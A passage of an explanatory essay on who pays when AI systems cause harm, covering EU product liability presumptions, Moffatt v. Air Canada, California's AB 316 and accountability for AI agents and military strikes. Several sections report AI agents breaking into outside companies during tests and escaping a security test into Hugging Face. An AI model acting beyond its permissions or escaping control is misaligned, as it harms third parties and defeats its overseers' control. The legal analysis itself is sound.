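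Foresight still matters in one defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions.

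Suppose the hospital bought its software in 2027. The company might object that its correction worked until the hospital added another. But if the software was defective, the hospital's contribution would not reduce what the company owed the family. The court would have to decide whether a safe product should have worked with local rules, or at least come with a warning about them. The hospital might also count as a manufacturer if its rule was a "substantial modification" outside the company's control. If both were liable, the family could collect the full amount from either one and leave the two to argue over their shares. The problem of many hands would remain, but it would fall on the organisations, which know far more about what happened than the injured person does.

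### Who pays for a missing record

Claimants normally lose if they cannot prove their case, so poor records tend to protect the defendant who kept them. The Directive changes this in several steps:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the score of 65 and a doctor's opinion that her symptoms called for a much higher one.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present complicated material in an understandable way.
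3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective. It presumes the same if the software obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if such a defect typically leads to such harm.
5. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the family need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the death, is likely. It does not have to explain how the AI system works.
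6. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The last step gives the company a reason to keep good records, because it needs them to rebut a presumption. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but no later than ten years after the product reached the market. Yet the AI Act lets companies delete some logs after six months. A company that does so may lose the only evidence that its software worked properly.

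The rules still have gaps. The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that lawfully deleted a log in March could argue in September that it had nothing to disclose. The recitals give software without the legally required means of logging as an example of a broken safety rule, but they don't mention logs that are later erased. The AI Act's logging duties also will not apply to this kind of hospital software before December 2027. The family would probably have to rely on the fifth step, and courts have not yet decided what counts as "excessively difficult".

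The Directive also leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. If the family sued only the software company, they might never obtain the hospital's change log and would then see only one of the two corrections.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people like Mr Odell, who suffer other kinds of harm and have to prove fault. The Commission proposed it in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let national courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation, so a claimant who had shown fault would not always have to prove how it led to the software's output.

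A 2024 study for the European Parliament argued that the Commission's AI liability proposal should cover general-purpose AI and suggested turning it into a regulation for all software. Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission had already announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

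The subject came up again a year later, after AI agents had broken into outside companies during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But a rulebook that lets regulators fine a company does not by itself compensate the people the company harmed.

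Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a liability act to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive is weak at those stages because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The companies that the AI agents broke into could not claim under the directive anyway, because only individuals can.

### Answering for a chatbot

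Jake Moffatt won a claim against Air Canada without any of these new rules. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page on the website that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund.

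The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada had made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- Relying on it had cost Moffatt money.

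Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his summary of an argument the airline never explained, though later accounts often attribute them to the airline. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

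Records mattered even in this small case. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada did not provide the contract terms it relied on or any evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers therefore accepted Moffatt's figure, reasoning that the airline would have produced evidence of a different fare if it had any. Courts can already choose to draw such an inference from missing evidence, whereas the EU's presumptions are mandatory when their conditions are met.

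The decision depended on a finding of negligence and does not bind other courts. But a German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

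California's AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which this defence had succeeded and cited Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. Business groups worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The bill's final text therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

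Under AB 316, a developer can no longer argue "the AI did it, not us", but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, which is close to Matthias's original point. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground of liability. Srinivasan (2026) adds that the statute does not divide liability between developers whose agents combined without anyone directly authorising it. She suggests that legislators could make each developer liable for the whole, divide liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. In Ms Brandt's case, the last option would first require deciding whether the office assistant or the purchasing agent was coordinating the order.

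### Who answers for an agent?

Commentators disagree on whether existing law is enough for such cases. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts liability law less than people tend to assume. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed. By contrast, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini, who focuses mainly on model developers, also considers existing law insufficient.

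The cot order shows how hard it can be to hold a model developer liable. The company that trained the purchasing agent's underlying model has no contract with Ms Brandt, did not set the £500 limit for confirming payments, and can point to three other companies that did make choices about her order. But if an agent injures someone, EU product law can make the model's developer liable alongside the product's manufacturer, because a model built into a product can count as a component. The developer is not liable, however, if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product.

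The dispute matters especially in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt current law covers agents that act beyond their instructions. Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if injured people can win them. Congress is drafting bills.

Courts have also begun to limit what a principal can authorise an AI agent to do. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts. The users had given permission, but Amazon had not. By June the case was before an appeal court.

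Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose classifying AI systems the way medieval English law classified dogs and their wild relatives. They consider how risky a system is and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). The better a system responds to its user, the more "domesticated" they call it.

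| | Someone can be held accountable | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot | "Fox": an open model that thousands of developers have altered |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": software that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create further agents |

The Harvard group compares AI systems to animals. Owners would answer for the equivalents of Pomeranians and pit bulls, with closer regulation of the pit bulls. The law would largely tolerate the equivalents of foxes, unless a creator had released a malicious model on purpose or been extremely careless. Medieval communities tried to eliminate wolves, and the group worries that regulators could struggle to hold anyone responsible for the AI equivalent.

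The scheme usefully draws attention to agents that nobody controls before they do any harm, but it helps less in deciding who pays. The hospital's software is clearly a pit bull, but the family's difficulty is that two organisations controlled it. The article's example of a partial wolf is also doubtful. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were out of control, but their owner was known, so an escaped dog is a better comparison. The law has long held owners responsible for what their escaped dogs do.

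### Accidents in war

Different rules apply to armed forces, and the two main ones may not cover an accident. Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it applies when a commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It therefore requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which software cannot do. A commander who orders an attack can be directly guilty, but the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. Some international tribunals have accepted recklessness as sufficient, but not an honest mistake.

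State responsibility does not depend on any individual's guilt. A state must make reparation when its armed forces break international law, even if they exceeded their orders. But an attack can kill civilians without breaking the law of war. The law forbids attacks that target civilians, fail to distinguish them from fighters or do them excessive harm, and it requires feasible precautions such as verifying the target. If soldiers take those precautions but still make an honest and reasonable mistake, the state can argue that it broke no rule.

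The strike on the farm truck could fall outside both. The commander waited for two confirmations and a legal review, and nobody intended to hit a civilian. A court might find that testing the vehicles separately was an inadequate precaution, but otherwise neither the commander nor the state would owe the farmer's family anything under these rules. Minab is a less clear example, because the reported failure to update old intelligence may have broken the duty to verify targets.

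Crootof, who blamed the Pentagon's process for Minab, proposed a remedy for such cases in *War Torts* (2022). States would have to pay for civilian harm from their acts in armed conflict, whether or not those acts were lawful. She compares this with domestic law, in which criminal courts punish offenders and civil courts compensate victims, and neither replaces the other. She recognises that the gap is older than AI, but AI-enabled weapons make it more pressing if they cause more deaths that nobody intended.

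The difficulty is getting states to accept liability. Armed forces already make some condolence payments, but they do so voluntarily and usually without admitting liability, and immunity rules keep most claims over combat out of American courts. A wealthy state might also come to treat compensation as the price of careless bombing, which is a good reason to keep prosecuting war crimes but not to deny victims' families compensation.

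### What a payment leaves out

Victims can be compensated without anyone learning what went wrong. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay without finding out why the airline's chatbot had given the wrong answer, and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. When a case settles, as Uber's did with Elaine Herzberg's family, there may be no public findings. Compensation also does not close Danaher's retribution gap, particularly if an insurer pays it.

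No-fault rules can make this worse, because a trial may reveal less about people's decisions when compensation is easier to win. To prove negligence, the hospital patient's family would have to investigate how the hospital managed its changes. If the family only had to show that the software was unsafe, it might win without anyone asking why the two organisations had not spoken to each other.

The Product Liability Directive partly offsets this. Disclosure can give the family documents it would otherwise never see, and member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts. But both depend on a case going far enough, and a company with embarrassing records has a strong reason to settle early.

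The objection is a good reason not to treat payment as the end of the matter, but a much weaker reason not to pay. A family with funeral costs should not have to wait until experts agree on whose fault the death was. The hospital could pay promptly while a safety investigator with access to both change logs finds out how the two corrections coincided. If the settlement required the family to keep quiet, the next hospital to install the update might repeat the mistake.
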